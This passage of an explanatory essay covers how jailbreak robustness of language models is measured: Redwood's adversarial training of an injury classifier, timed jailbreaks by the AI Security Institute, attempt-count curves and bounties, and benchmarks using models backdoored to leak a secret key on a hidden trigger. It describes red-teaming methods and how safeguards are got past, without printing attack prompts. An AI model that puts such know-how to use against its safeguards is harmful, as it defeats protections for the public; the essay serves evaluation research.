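Schwinn and colleagues propose simplifying the tests by narrowing the forbidden output while leaving the input unrestricted. Bounded tests of image classifiers, by contrast, were exact because they restricted the input. Each kind of harm would have its own benchmark. For example, one might cover only explicit instructions to use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general.

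They would also measure some attacks without judging harm. In one example, a developer trains a model to reveal a secret key only when the input contains a hidden trigger. The tester knows that a successful input exists and can check automatically whether the key appears in the answer. If one attack finds the key in 30 of 100 such models and another in 60, the second is the better search method. They suggest that companies could supply such models, and that researchers should have access to fixed versions of commercial systems, because earlier results can't be reproduced after a developer silently updates a model.

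Success on these tests would not show that a chatbot is safe, as Schwinn and colleagues themselves point out. Real attackers face whole systems, with filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of users, and people have found some simple weaknesses after automated attacks missed them. The proposal is more convincing as a way to improve attacks than to measure safety. Better attacks would still make safety tests more informative, because a failed search would be stronger evidence of safety.

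### Redwood's minutes per failure

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to measure robustness by how long people took to find a failure. Paul Christiano, whose essay on worst-case failures preceded the bird-or-bicycle contest, had proposed the project. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that continued short stories. One language model read three sentences and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation that injured a character, and the researchers counted letting one through as a catastrophe.

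Attackers could write any text, as long as human judges agreed that the continuation was injurious. The classifier went through three rounds of adversarial training: on examples that contractors wrote by hand, on automatic paraphrases of those, and on examples that contractors wrote using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

Random sampling barely distinguished the classifiers. Contractors found injuries in 2,447 of 100,033 ordinary snippets. Three of the four classifiers compared missed two of these and the other missed three, at strict settings that also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured the average time contractors spent per failure found. The table gives these averages in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

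| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Training roughly doubled the time it took to find each failure, but a contractor with the tool could still find about two an hour. The failures did seem milder, though this judgement rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

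Ziegler later assessed the project more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which he published in September 2022 under the username dmz (2022). The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to construct a blatantly violent example that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize signs of the contractors' examples. If so, the doubling overstates how much harder it would be for someone who wrote differently to fool the classifier.

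Redwood then moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, much as Schwinn and colleagues later recommended. Measuring effort has since become a common way to report tests of far more capable models.

### Hours, attempts and prizes

The AI Security Institute often reports how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that, as of May, the institute's team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

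The institute's earlier figures give some idea of what counts as a long time to jailbreak a model. Davies (2025), who leads that team, describes in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart. This 42-fold increase is in line with the 40-fold difference in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though the report's figure applies only to certain kinds of malicious request. Every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

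A single safety score for a model can be misleading because resistance to jailbreaks can vary with the type of request. Davies says one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes improvements in jailbreak resistance to developers' work on safeguards, not to more capable models. Across models, scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

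The hours also depend on what the testers know. For earlier joint work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to do the same work, so six hours with such help would be more reassuring than six hours without it.

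OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, count attempts instead of hours. An automated attacker converses with the model and adjusts its approach based on the replies. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots the pass rate against n and reports that Astra did better than earlier models. The attackers differed from those used in training, which reduces the risk that Redwood suspected in its own results. OpenAI tested the model without the public version's additional safeguards, so the results can't be compared directly with the institute's six hours.

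A curve of this kind contains information that an average leaves out. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, whatever the forbidden request. The model would withstand 20 attempts on 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of requests. Suppose that with a second model, attempts never succeed on half the requests and succeed 10% of the time on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 5%, but this model would withstand 20 attempts on about 56% of requests. The second model is safer against a persistent attacker, although both would score the same on a one-attempt test.

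Developers publish averages as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on those tests, but it doesn't show how long a determined person would take to find a request that works.

Prizes can help estimate, in money, how much effort an attack takes. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes OpenAI's offer of $25,000 for a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5, in one of the company's products, answer all five questions in a biological safety set. Testing was to run for 91 days, almost exactly as long as a defence had to survive in the bird-or-bicycle contest. If nobody claims such a prize, the task may be very hard, or the prize may be too small. An expert who expected to need 200 hours and could earn $150 an hour elsewhere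 would have no financial reason to try.

### No failure in N hours

Suppose a team finds nothing in N hours. If its members find failures at a steady rate, with an average of T hours between them, the probability of that result is

e^(−N/T)

For N = 90 and T = 30, this is about 5%. A team that works for 90 hours without success can therefore be fairly confident that its average time to a failure is more than 30 hours, but it can't conclude that no failure exists. If the true average were 40 hours, then 1,000 people with the same skills, each trying for an hour, would find about 25 failures.

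Assuming a steady rate is also optimistic, because a team that keeps trying the same few ideas learns less with each hour, and Redwood's contractors tended to reuse tactics that had worked. The result applies only to people with similar skills, tools and access, and to the version of the model they tested. Redwood's tool, for example, made contractors much faster without any change to the classifier. OpenAI similarly warns that observing no failures in its tests of Astra's own conduct does not establish reliability across settings.

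A long search for failures also doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Redwood's training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, but the classifier missed two injuries in the random sample both before and after training. A developer worried about accidents would need to test on a random sample large enough to contain rare failures.

A success is more conclusive, because a single harmful answer proves that the model can produce one. The time it took is still a rough measure, since under the same steady-rate assumption, one success after six hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours. An increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is much stronger evidence of a real difference. If two models were equally hard to break and the team timed one success on each, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one comparison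 in 43. The testers had probably also gained experience in between, which should have made them faster.

The average time needed to find a jailbreak, even if accurate, applies only to the first person to find it. If that person publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it within minutes until the developer blocks it. Making jailbreaks take hours longer to find protects the public mainly when the developer can use that time to notice the attempts and close the account.
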